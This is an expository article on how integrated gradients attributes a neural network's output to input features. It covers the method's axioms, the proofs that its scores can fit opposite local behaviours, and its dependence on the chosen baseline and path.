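# Evidence that integrated gradients can mislead about what drives a neural network's output

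## How integrated gradients works and what it promises

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining single predictions of a neural network. It assigns every part of an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, a number that should reflect how much that part contributed to the network's output. Three researchers at Google, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on networks that label photographs, grade a diabetic eye disease, sort questions by the type of answer they call for, translate English into German, and predict whether a molecule is active against a given target. The method takes little compute, needs no change to the network and has mathematical guarantees that many competing methods lack. Those guarantees may not amount to what a user wants from an explanation, and researchers have since found many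 cases in which IG scores are misleading.

A feature is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel or a patient's age. The network is a function F that takes n features x₁, …, xₙ and returns one number, such as the probability that a picture shows a fireboat. A feature attribution is a list of scores a₁, …, aₙ, in which aᵢ represents the contribution of xᵢ. IG measures contributions against a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. For photographs, the baseline is usually a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the use of a baseline by analogy with blame, arguing that people who hold a cause responsible for an outcome compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause.

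### Gradients and saturation

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, it is the feature's coefficient. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the person has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, multiplying each gradient by the amount invested shows that the first contributes more to the final capital, $105,000 compared with $10,000.

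For a linear model that multiplication is all one needs. In a neural network the gradient varies from point to point, and it can be close to zero at the very input that needs explaining, because the output has already levelled off. This is saturation. The standard example has one feature and one ReLU, a common building block of networks that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise:

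f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function is 0 at x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. Suppose the input is x = 2 and the baseline is 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 between them, and x must account for the whole rise because it is the only feature. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so multiplying it by the input also gives 0. The same Google team, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), had looked for this flattening, called saturation, in various networks in an earlier paper, *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. They found it widespread across inputs, so that important features could have tiny gradients.

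IG avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, rather than taking it only at the input. As the feature moves from 0 to 2, the slope of f is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying that by the feature's change of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output.

### The formula and its properties

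With many features, IG moves all of them together along the straight line from x′ to x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input), the integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. For a photograph with a black baseline, the points on the line are copies of the photograph at different brightness levels.

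Nobody solves the integral exactly for a real network. Software computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for the highly nonlinear translation network. In the one-ReLU example, 20 steps give 0.9 and 200 steps give 0.99 (taking the slope at the kink as 0, as software normally does). Users can check these sums without solving the integral, because the scores must add up to the change in output, which is 1 here. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check to every user.

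That adding-up rule, called completeness, is the first of the axioms they claim IG satisfies. It means that the scores of all features sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Sensitivity has two parts. A feature gets a non-zero score if it is the only difference between input and baseline and the outputs differ, and it gets a score of zero if the function does not depend on it (other authors call this second part "dummy"). Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores, even if their internals differ. Symmetry means that two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

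Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path. Multiplying the slope at each small step by the size of the step, then adding up the results, gives the total change. Implementation invariance holds because gradients depend only on the function that the network computes. Among competing methods, the plain gradient violates sensitivity, as the saturated example shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through the layers, violate implementation invariance because they can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

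SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the other well-known method that is both complete and linear. It scores a feature by the average change in output when that feature is added, over every order in which the features could be added. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Its variants differ in what they substitute for an absent feature.

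Two methods can satisfy most of these axioms and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller, so IG gives x₁ the full credit of 1 and x₂ none. The Shapley rule gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

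### What the uniqueness theorems prove

The 2017 paper also claimed, in two steps, that IG is the only method with a particular set of properties. It first claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some route from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the dummy half of sensitivity. It then claimed that the straight line is the only route that also preserves symmetry. Both steps turned out to need correction.

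Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, challenged the first step with the function x₁·x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). They chose a path that raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, then brings x₂ back to 0. This path satisfies all four axioms and gives the scores (1, −1). A path on which each feature moves only towards its final value cannot give a negative score here, so the axioms allow more methods than the claim did. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, challenged the second step. The symmetry axiom applies only when two interchangeable features have equal values, so a method can satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and other paths in the rest. They called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines.

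Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, establish the claim rigorously by changing the axioms. They prove four results, each with its own list of axioms.

Among methods that follow a single route without backtracking, only IG satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance, the requirement that scores stay the same when a user converts a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match. The second result covers attribution methods in general. It keeps linearity, completeness and scale invariance, adds a rule that no score may be negative when moving features towards the input never lowers the output, and adds proportionality: if a model depends only on the sum of its features, and the baseline is zero, each feature earns credit in proportion to its size. The third combines completeness, linearity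 and dummy with a comparison rule. If one model is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as a second model is in another, the first feature must earn at least as much credit per unit of change. (For networks with ReLUs the theorem needs a slightly stronger version.)

The fourth result is that, for smooth functions, IG is the only method that meets two conditions. It divides a product of powers among the features in proportion to their exponents, and its scores for a function are the limit of its scores for ever closer polynomial approximations. For example, suppose the output is x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ and both features go from 0 to 2, which raises the output from 0 to 2¹⁰¹. IG gives x₁ 100/101 of this increase, because x₁ enters the product a hundred times and x₂ once, whereas the Shapley rule splits the increase evenly.

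These are real theorems, and anyone who accepts one of the four lists of axioms has to accept IG, but they do not show that the axioms suit a given purpose. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for dividing costs among investors than for explaining a network, and they think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. In their view, the distinctive axioms indicate the contexts in which IG is the right choice. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that once a user has fixed the path, a set of natural axioms determines the formula, which leaves the path itself as the open choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

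A sharper criticism is that axioms of this type don't define a correct explanation. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, though they regard sensitivity and similar axioms as useful sanity checks. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare attributions to statistics such as the mean or the p-value. Both compress a complicated object into a few numbers, which are useful only if people know which question they answer. The paper notes that one respectable way to give a formula a meaning is to list the properties that any measure of the concept must have, then prove that only one formula has them. The uniqueness theorems for IG take this approach. But it works only if the properties really belong to the everyday idea of an "important" feature, and min(x₁, x₂) suggests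 that this idea is too loose to settle even a two-feature case. Bordt and colleagues also point out that different attribution methods give very different answers to what is supposedly the same question, so the methods cannot all be measuring the same thing.

### The case for the method

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found the obvious experiments inadequate. One can delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the output falls, but it may fall only because the damaged picture is unlike anything in the training data. One can also check whether the scores land on the object in the picture, but a network may legitimately use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly. In each case a bad result could come from the altered data, the model or the attribution method, and one cannot tell which from the experiment. Axioms, they argue, at least remove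 errors that come from the attribution method. That is too strong if "error" means any gap between a score and what a reader takes it to mean, but it is fair for the specific faults that the axioms rule out, such as a zero score for the only feature that changed.

Completeness is also attractive in practice because it gives the scores the same units as the model's output. If a model sets insurance premiums, a user can read each score as a share of the difference between a customer's output and the baseline output, and the shares add up to the whole difference. A plain gradient can't be read this way. For one molecule in the 2017 paper, bonded pairs of atoms made up 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%.

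IG also takes much less computation than the exact Shapley rule, which averages over every ordering of the features. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 features, and a single ordering takes 10,000 calls to the network. IG needs a few hundred calls at most, which is part of the reason researchers now also apply it to components inside language models.

Integrated gradients (IG) has also helped researchers find problems in networks. In one chemistry network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms and so could not distinguish certain atoms. In the question classifier, the scores showed that the word "charles" was a trigger for yes/no answers. These cases are stronger evidence for the method than images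 in which IG highlights lesions on a retina, because an explanation can look right to a doctor without matching what the network computes.

Ancona and colleagues compared IG on an image of a handwritten zero with occlusion, which blanks out one pixel at a time and records the change in output. IG gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while occlusion did not. When the researchers removed pixels in order of score, the first few removed under occlusion's ranking changed the output more. After about 20 pixels, IG's ranking had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion better describes each pixel in isolation and that IG better captures pixels acting together. The comparison covers only one digit and one network, but it illustrates how two methods can disagree because they measure different things.

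### Three questions a reader may put to a score

People who look at an attribution usually want to know something more specific than which features are "important". They could be asking at least three different questions, and the small examples above are enough to tell them apart.

One question is whether changing the feature would change the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define this in terms of the model's values when feature j moves within a small distance δ of its present value. A rejected loan applicant who wonders whether a higher credit score would help is asking about this local behaviour. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a small change in x leaves the output the same. The gradient of 0, which looked like a failure earlier, is now correct, and the IG score of 1 would mislead anyone who took it as a sign that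 x is worth adjusting. IG describes how the output changes along the path from the baseline, and most of that path may lie far from the input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about this weakness that covers all complete and linear methods.

Another question is whether the model's computation uses the feature, which one can call reliance. The dummy axiom guarantees that if IG assigns a feature a non-zero score, the function depends on that feature somewhere. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because "somewhere" may be a point on the line that resembles no real input. A score of 0 does not guarantee that the function ignores the feature. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, IG gives x₂ a score of 0, yet setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Reliance also has no definite meaning until one specifies a test for it. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for measuring feature importance,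 distinguishes tests that shuffle a feature's values, resample them in line with the other features, or retrain the model without the feature, and these tests can give different results.

The last is whether the feature is related to the true answer in the data. This matters to a medical researcher who wants to learn about a disease from a model, but the IG formula contains only the model, the input and the baseline, not the data. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may rely on age to correct the blood pressure reading, although age by itself carries no information about who is ill. "Related" can mean that a feature helps to predict the answer on its own, or that it helps once the other features are known. Age in this example is related only in the second sense. *A Guide to Feature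 Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes these two properties and shows that neither implies the other.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, faced the same choice when they compared two versions of Shapley-based scores. They argued that the choice depends on the application, and found that one version did better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. *Null importance* (2026) concludes that methods that target different notions of relevance should not be substituted for one another or compared on the same benchmark.

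A score can mislead in three ways. It can suggest that adjusting a feature will change the output when it will not, misstate what the computation depends on, or point to a feature that has no bearing on the real-world answer. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the first error, which is about local behaviour. Researchers test for the second by building models by hand to follow a known rule and by intervening directly on the components of language models. They test for the third using data sets with features like age in the blood pressure example, though an IG score that fails this test may still describe the model accurately.

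## Proofs that one attribution can fit opposite model behaviours

A rejected loan applicant who sees a high score next to "credit history" may conclude that a longer credit history would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that two models can respond in opposite ways when a feature changes slightly from its present value, yet give every feature exactly the same attributions. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether a longer history would help. The theorem, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024, covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP.

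### Five models with one feature

A model with a single feature shows how this happens. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output, so the only IG score must equal f(1) − f(0). The model's behaviour between or beyond those two points cannot affect that score. Each model below has f(0) = 0 and keeps its last slope past t = 1.

| Model | IG score | Slope at the input |
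|---|---|---|
| The line f(t) = t | 1 | 1 |
| Rises with slope 4 to t = 0.5, then falls with slope 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Rises with slope 2 to t = 0.5, then stays level | 1 | 0 |
| Falls with slope 1 to t = 0.5, then rises with slope 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays at 0 throughout | 0 | 0 |

Suppose t is the length of an applicant's credit history, suitably scaled, and f is the lender's rating of the applicant. Near the input, a longer history raises the rating under the linear model but lowers it twice as fast under the model that rises and then falls. IG gives 1 in both cases. This is calculated correctly, since the second model's slopes of 4 and −2 each hold for half the path and average to 1, which is the change in output. The reader's mistake is to take the 1 as a description of what happens near the input. The model that levels off also gets 1, although small changes in t near the input don't affect its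 output.

A score of 0 is no more reliable. In the model whose output falls and then rises, the output returns to its starting value, so IG gives t a score of 0 even though any small change in t alters the output. A model that ignores t gets the same score.

These examples do not depend on sharp corners. The smooth curve f(t) = 4t − 3t² also goes from 0 to 1 and gets an IG score of 1, but its slope is 4 at the baseline and −2 at the input.

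### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's question as a hypothesis test. The reader picks an input x, a feature j and a distance δ, and chooses between two hypotheses about how the output changes as xⱼ moves by up to δ, for example that it rises with the feature or that it falls. The reader chooses by applying a rule to the attributions, such as "choose 'rises' if the score is positive". The rule can be as complicated as the reader likes and can include randomness.

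Sensitivity and specificity measure how well the rule distinguishes between two hypotheses, labelled "positive" and "negative". Sensitivity (unrelated to the sensitivity axiom) is the worst-case probability that the rule answers "positive", taken over all models for which the positive hypothesis is true. Specificity is the worst-case probability that it answers "negative", taken over all models for which the negative hypothesis is true. A reader who ignores the attributions and answers "positive" with probability 70% has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. The two add up to 100% for any such guess and 200% for a perfect rule.

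The theorem is that no rule based only on the scores of a complete and linear method can have a total above 100%. It rests on two assumptions:

- The baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood under study. For a single fixed baseline, this means that the baseline value of the feature is more than δ away from xⱼ. If the user averages over a distribution of baselines, some of them must be that far away.
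- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions, like those in the table. Neural networks with ReLUs satisfy this easily. Linear models do not, and for them IG is just the coefficient times the change in the feature, so its sign can be read back into a slope.

The proof has two parts, and the table already contains most of the first. It starts with any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. Each model is unconstrained outside the neighbourhood, so one can adjust it there until the difference between the output at the input and the average output at the baseline takes any chosen value. With a single baseline, that means choosing f(x′). With many baselines, only a small share of them needs to lie outside the neighbourhood, though a smaller share requires a more extreme model. If only 10% lie outside, the model's output there has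 to change by 10 to shift the average by 1.

The argument extends to many features. If a model depends on feature j alone, a complete method that gives unused features a score of zero must give feature j a score of f(xⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ), as Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) state explicitly in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. If the method is also linear, each feature in a sum of one-feature functions gets the score from its own function. Terms in the other features can therefore bring those features' scores to the required values without changing how the output responds to feature j. Two models can then have the same list of scores and opposite behaviour around x.

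For the second part, suppose the rule outputs "positive" with probability q when given this list of scores. The list is its only input, so this probability is the same for both models. Its sensitivity is at most q, because "positive" is correct for one model, and its specificity is at most 1 − q, because "positive" is wrong for the other, so their sum is at most 1.

Some later papers describe this result inaccurately. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but IG has both properties, and the theorem is about methods that have both. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. The theorem concerns the difference between what certain scores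 contain and what a reader wants to infer from them, and does not compare methods.

Caraker and colleagues' own impossibility result concerns retraining. When features are strongly correlated, training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce equally good models that rely on different features. No ranking can then reflect each model, stay the same across runs and order every feature at once. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. This is a serious problem for anyone who reports "the most important feature", but the scores may still describe each model correctly. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that attributions can mislead even when the model is fixed.

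### Recourse and spurious features

The theorem applies directly to recourse, a common use of attributions in which a person wants to know how to change a feature to get a better outcome. The straight-line model and the rise-and-fall model have the same score but call for opposite advice, so no method of turning complete and linear scores into advice is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The other task is the search for spurious features, inputs that a model should not respond to, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray. A score near zero does not necessarily mean that the model ignores the mark. For the model whose output falls and then rises, the score is exactly zero, yet the output still changes with the feature. The model whose output levels off would produce a false alarm. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for this task too, no rule based on the scores has a guaranteed advantage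 over guessing.

Companies do use attributions in roughly the way that the theorem calls into question. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) describes how lenders meet consumer protection rules by giving applicants a list of the features with the highest importance scores. It shows that such lists can contain "reasons without recourse", features that would not change the prediction if the applicant acted on them. Some applicants receive these reasons when nothing they could do would change the decision. The paper proposes replacing importance scores with a responsiveness score, the probability that a person can reach the desired prediction by changing a given feature. It examines SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, so it is not evidence about how often IG misleads borrowers.

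Cheon and colleagues overstate the theorem when they write that complete and linear methods "perform no better than random guessing". The theorem shows only that such methods can fail to do better. It rules out a guarantee that holds for the whole class of models, but a rule that reads a positive IG score as "increase this feature" may still work well on many of them.

### When the plain gradient does better

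The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the right answer if the reader's question is local enough, while IG can still fail on the same question. In the table, the slope at the input gives the right answer for all five models when δ is smaller than 0.5, because each model is a straight line over that range.

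How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the model. The model that rises and then falls has a slope of −2 at the input, so lowering t should raise the output. Lowering t by 0.25 does raise it, from 1 to 1.5, but lowering t by 0.9 reduces it to 0.4. The gradient's advantage is real, but a user who has only the gradient doesn't know where the straight piece ends, so can't tell over what range the advantage holds.

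A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often IG goes wrong on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with an average-case result. In one simple family of models, with a baseline that averages zero, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

A variant of the one-feature example shows how a figure like this can arise. Suppose the model has slope a from 0 to 0.5 and slope b after that, where a and b are drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. The IG score is (a + b)/2, and the slope at the input is b. These have opposite signs when a and b differ in sign and a is larger in size. The signs of a and b differ half the time, and a is larger in half of those cases, so the score and the slope have opposite signs one quarter of the time.

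The score has the wrong sign more often when more of the path lies far from the input. If the bend is at 0.9 and the slopes come from a normal distribution, the sign is wrong about 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Real networks are not random in this way, and the slopes at the two ends of the path may well be related. The calculation still shows that the score's reliability depends on how closely the gradient at the input resembles the gradients along the rest of the path.

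### The experiment on trained networks

To test ordinary networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of eight datasets, some made up of tables of numbers and others of images, and used 20 test examples. Here a researcher can find the right answer by running the network on altered inputs, and so doesn't have to rely on how an explanation looks.

They reported the results as ROC curves. An ROC curve applies the rule "answer 'positive' if the score is above a threshold" and plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and a useful score gives a curve well above it. Unlike the quantities in the theorem, these curves are averages over actual networks and examples, so a curve near the diagonal cannot be due to a few contrived models.

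The curves for IG and SHAP stayed near the diagonal. Simpler methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

The tabular results are stronger evidence against IG in particular than the image results, where methods outside the theorem's scope also failed. If a simpler score can predict local behaviour on the same tabular networks, then an explanation method can capture that information, and IG loses it. The tabular results also fit the theoretical result that methods without the completeness property can do well on local questions. On the image data, the methods may have failed because the networks are so nonlinear within the chosen neighbourhood that no short summary computed for one input could describe them, but the curves alone cannot establish this.

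The experiment is also fairly small, and it tests local behaviour. A near-diagonal curve for IG means that its scores poorly predict what happens when a feature changes slightly. It does not show whether those scores correctly identify what the network's computation relies on.

### Running the model instead

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state exactly what they want to know and then evaluate the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In the one-feature example, one extra evaluation at t = 1.1 is enough. The five models in the table give 1.1, 0.8, 1, 0.1 and 0, so the user can see which way each output moves.

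Questions that users actually have take more evaluations to answer, but the number can be manageable. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature by at most δ would get a loan approved. If 5% of the values in that range would work, 60 values chosen at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If none of the 60 works, the user can conclude that successful values are probably rare, and this conclusion has a known error rate, which an IG score does not provide.

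Checking one feature in this way takes no more computation than a typical IG calculation, and it requires only the model's outputs, whereas IG requires access to its gradients. With many features, IG has the advantage because it scores them all with the same set of gradients, while direct checks must be repeated for each one. At 60 evaluations per pixel, a 100 × 100 image would take 600,000 evaluations. Testing changes to several features at once can take far more, since a grid with ten values for each of 20 features has 10²⁰ points. A user who doesn't yet know which features to check may therefore still want a score that is quick to compute to narrow the list, provided that direct checks follow. However, a feature with a score of zero may still matter.

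Direct evaluation shares a difficulty with attributions. Changing one feature while holding the others fixed can produce an input outside the data distribution, such as an applicant whose income doubles while the ratio of debt to income stays the same. The result will correctly describe the model's behaviour but may be useless to the applicant. Restricting the altered inputs to changes a person could actually make solves this problem, and direct evaluation at least makes clear where to apply that restriction.

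### How much an explanation narrows down the model

To apply the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, a reader must name a question in advance. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study the broader possibility that an explanation might reveal nothing substantial about the model, whatever the question.

Günther and colleagues represent what the reader already knows as a class of possible models. Learning the prediction at the input rules out every model that would have predicted something else, and seeing the explanation then rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the set left after the prediction alone.

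The measure is Rademacher complexity, which describes how well the functions in a set can fit random labels of +1 and −1 on random data points. A set that can fit any labels places no real constraint on what the model does elsewhere. The definition excludes empty explanations, such as one that simply repeats the prediction, which is perfectly faithful but eliminates no models.

For linear models, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. Adding tiny, steep ripples to these models makes the gradient uninformative, because it then reflects the ripple at one point rather than the overall trend. The gradient is also uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, even if there is a limit on how steep the model can be. It becomes informative once there is also a limit on how fast the gradient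 can change, and Günther and colleagues show that a guarantee of stability around the input can serve the same purpose.

The success of gradients on local tasks has a limit. A gradient correctly describes the model's behaviour in a small enough neighbourhood of an input, but a reader who knows nothing else about the model cannot tell how small that neighbourhood must be.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP draws on the model's behaviour over a much larger region. The same is true of sums of one-feature functions when each function is such a tree. This holds even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in these models, apart from a constant, because the contribution at one point does not determine the rest of the function. For trees of limited depth, SHAP is informative.

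The paper mentions IG among the gradient-based methods, but none of these propositions proves that IG is uninformative. The proofs use only the gradient at the input, and Günther and colleagues say that IG "might behave differently" because its path crosses a larger part of the input space.

A similar argument does work for IG in one important case, though they do not give it. Suppose there are two or more features, the data are spread over the whole input space, and the reader knows only that the model is smooth and its output lies between −1 and 1. IG depends on the model's gradients along one straight line. A line has no width, so random data points will almost surely miss it. One can therefore leave the model unchanged in a very thin tube around the line, which preserves the prediction and every IG score, and reshape it outside the tube to fit any labels. Models that share a given set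 of IG scores can thus fit random labels as well as models that share only the prediction, so the scores are uninformative in this sense.

The gradient depends on the model's behaviour at a point and IG on its behaviour along a line, but both the point and the line are negligible parts of a space with many dimensions. The conclusion that one attribution can fit opposite behaviours holds only for a reader who knows almost nothing about the model. It would not automatically apply to models whose gradients change slowly, because their behaviour in a narrow tube around the line constrains their behaviour nearby.

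Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that explanations of this type, as they stand, are suitable for auditing or for the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. The mathematics supports the demand for extra information, but it is less clear how much is enough. Their framework classes an explanation as either informative or not, so even a very small reduction in complexity counts as informative, though it may be of no use to anyone. They acknowledge that measuring the amount of information remains to be done.

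### Are trained networks better behaved?

An obvious objection is that all these proofs cover models nobody would train. A network trained on real data might bend much less than the models in the table. The closest thing to a published version of this objection comes from Taimeskhanov and Garreau, who show what conditions a model would have to meet to count as well behaved.

For one feature, the argument is a line of calculus. If f is smooth, then

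f(1) − f(0) = f′(1) − ½ f″(c)

for some point c between 0 and 1. The left side is the IG score and f′(1) is the slope at the input. If the curvature f″ never exceeds M in size, the score and the slope differ by at most M/2, so they must have the same sign whenever the slope is steeper than that. The curve 4t − 3t² escapes this guarantee because its curvature is −6 everywhere. Half of 6 is 3, which is larger than its slope of 2 at the input.

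Taimeskhanov and Garreau generalise this to many features. They prove that if a method is complete and linear and gives unused features a score of zero, its scores must equal the gradient multiplied by the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is small if the model's curvature is small and the method is stable, meaning that a slight change in the model's outputs can change the scores only slightly.

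IG does not always have that stability. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output of the model 0.01 × sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) stays within 0.01 of zero everywhere and is exactly zero along the path. But its IG scores are +10 and −10, because the partial derivatives along the path are 10 and −10. So the theorem, as stated, does not apply to IG. But a similar bound follows directly from the IG formula. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, the average gradient along the path differs from the gradient at the input by at most M/2 times the distance from baseline to input.

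That distance can be large. It is 50 between a black baseline and a 100 × 100 grey image with every pixel at half brightness, which allows a discrepancy of 25M in a gradient whose individual components may be tiny. ReLU networks have no finite M, because their gradient jumps at every kink. Taimeskhanov and Garreau handle such networks by smoothing them slightly, but less smoothing means higher curvature at the kinks and a weaker bound.

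Günther and colleagues cite computer vision research that produced accurate image classifiers with low curvature. IG could be a reasonable guide to the local behaviour of such models.

IG would then also add little, because low curvature means that the gradient hardly changes between the baseline and the input. Multiplying the plain gradient by the change in the feature gives nearly the same scores with much less computation. IG was designed to deal with saturation, where the gradient changes a great deal along the path. Its scores are least reliable as a guide to small changes on the models where it improves most on the gradient. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also see the similarity between IG and multiplying the gradient by the input as a concern. They suggest that known faults of the simpler method, such as a tendency to pick out edges in an image whatever the network does, may carry over to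 every method that satisfies these axioms.

The experiment by Bilodeau and colleagues is therefore the best evidence in this group about ordinarily trained networks, and it does not support the idea that training removes the problem.

### Does the theorem test IG on the wrong question?

A defender of IG can accept every proof so far and reply that the method is meant to explain a difference from a baseline, which is why its formula contains one, and not to describe local behaviour. Before the theorem appeared, Ancona and colleagues had already called a method local if it describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, and global if it describes the effect of a feature relative to a baseline. They classed IG as global. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes the same distinction and recommends comparing local and global explanations separately, since they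 capture different things.

This reply is correct about the formula, and the theorem reflects it by requiring the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood. If δ is large enough to include the baseline, the construction leaves no room to alter the model along the path outside the neighbourhood, and IG can answer some questions exactly. With a single feature, the IG score equals the amount the output would fall if the feature returned to its baseline value.

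The theorem is strong evidence against a common way of reading IG scores, but only weak evidence that IG fails at what it was designed to do. A lender might rank features by IG and give a rejected applicant the top of the list as the reasons for the decision. The lender wants to know how the model behaves near that applicant's data, but IG scores depend on the model's behaviour along the whole path from a baseline to that data, and neither the lender nor the applicant could detect this mismatch from the scores alone.

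This defence also weakens the case for using IG. With one feature, anyone can find the difference from the baseline by running the model twice, without gradients or integrals. IG is needed only when several features change together and the total has to be divided among them. The right division is then itself in doubt, as the disagreement between IG and the Shapley rule over min(x₁, x₂) showed. If a reader asks "what was this feature's share of the difference?" instead of "what would happen if this feature changed?", IG does give an answer, but that answer depends on the rule for sharing and on the baseline the user chose.

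## Experiments that change only the baseline or the path

The choice of baseline can change the attributions IG produces. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ and the input is (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), both features rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each feature is the current value of the other, which averages 1/2 along the path, so each feature scores 0.5. From the baseline (1, 0), x₁ stays at 1 and scores 0, while x₂ scores 1.

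| Baseline | Change in output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Every row uses the same model and input and satisfies completeness, so checking the sum cannot show which baseline is suitable. Three of the baselines give the same total. With the baseline (2, 2), both features appear to lower the output.

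Changing the path also changes the scores. With the baseline still at (0, 0), raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives scores of 0 and 1, because raising x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0. Raising x₂ first gives 1 and 0. The uniqueness theorems favour the straight line because it treats interchangeable features equally, but as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, the choice of a straight line does not come from any guarantee of faithfulness.

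### Features that match the baseline

A feature at its baseline value scores zero, however steep the gradient, because IG multiplies by the feature's distance from the baseline, which *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls the "delta". With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get no credit. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a photograph of black jets for which IG marks the jets as unimportant, although they are the objects the network is classifying.

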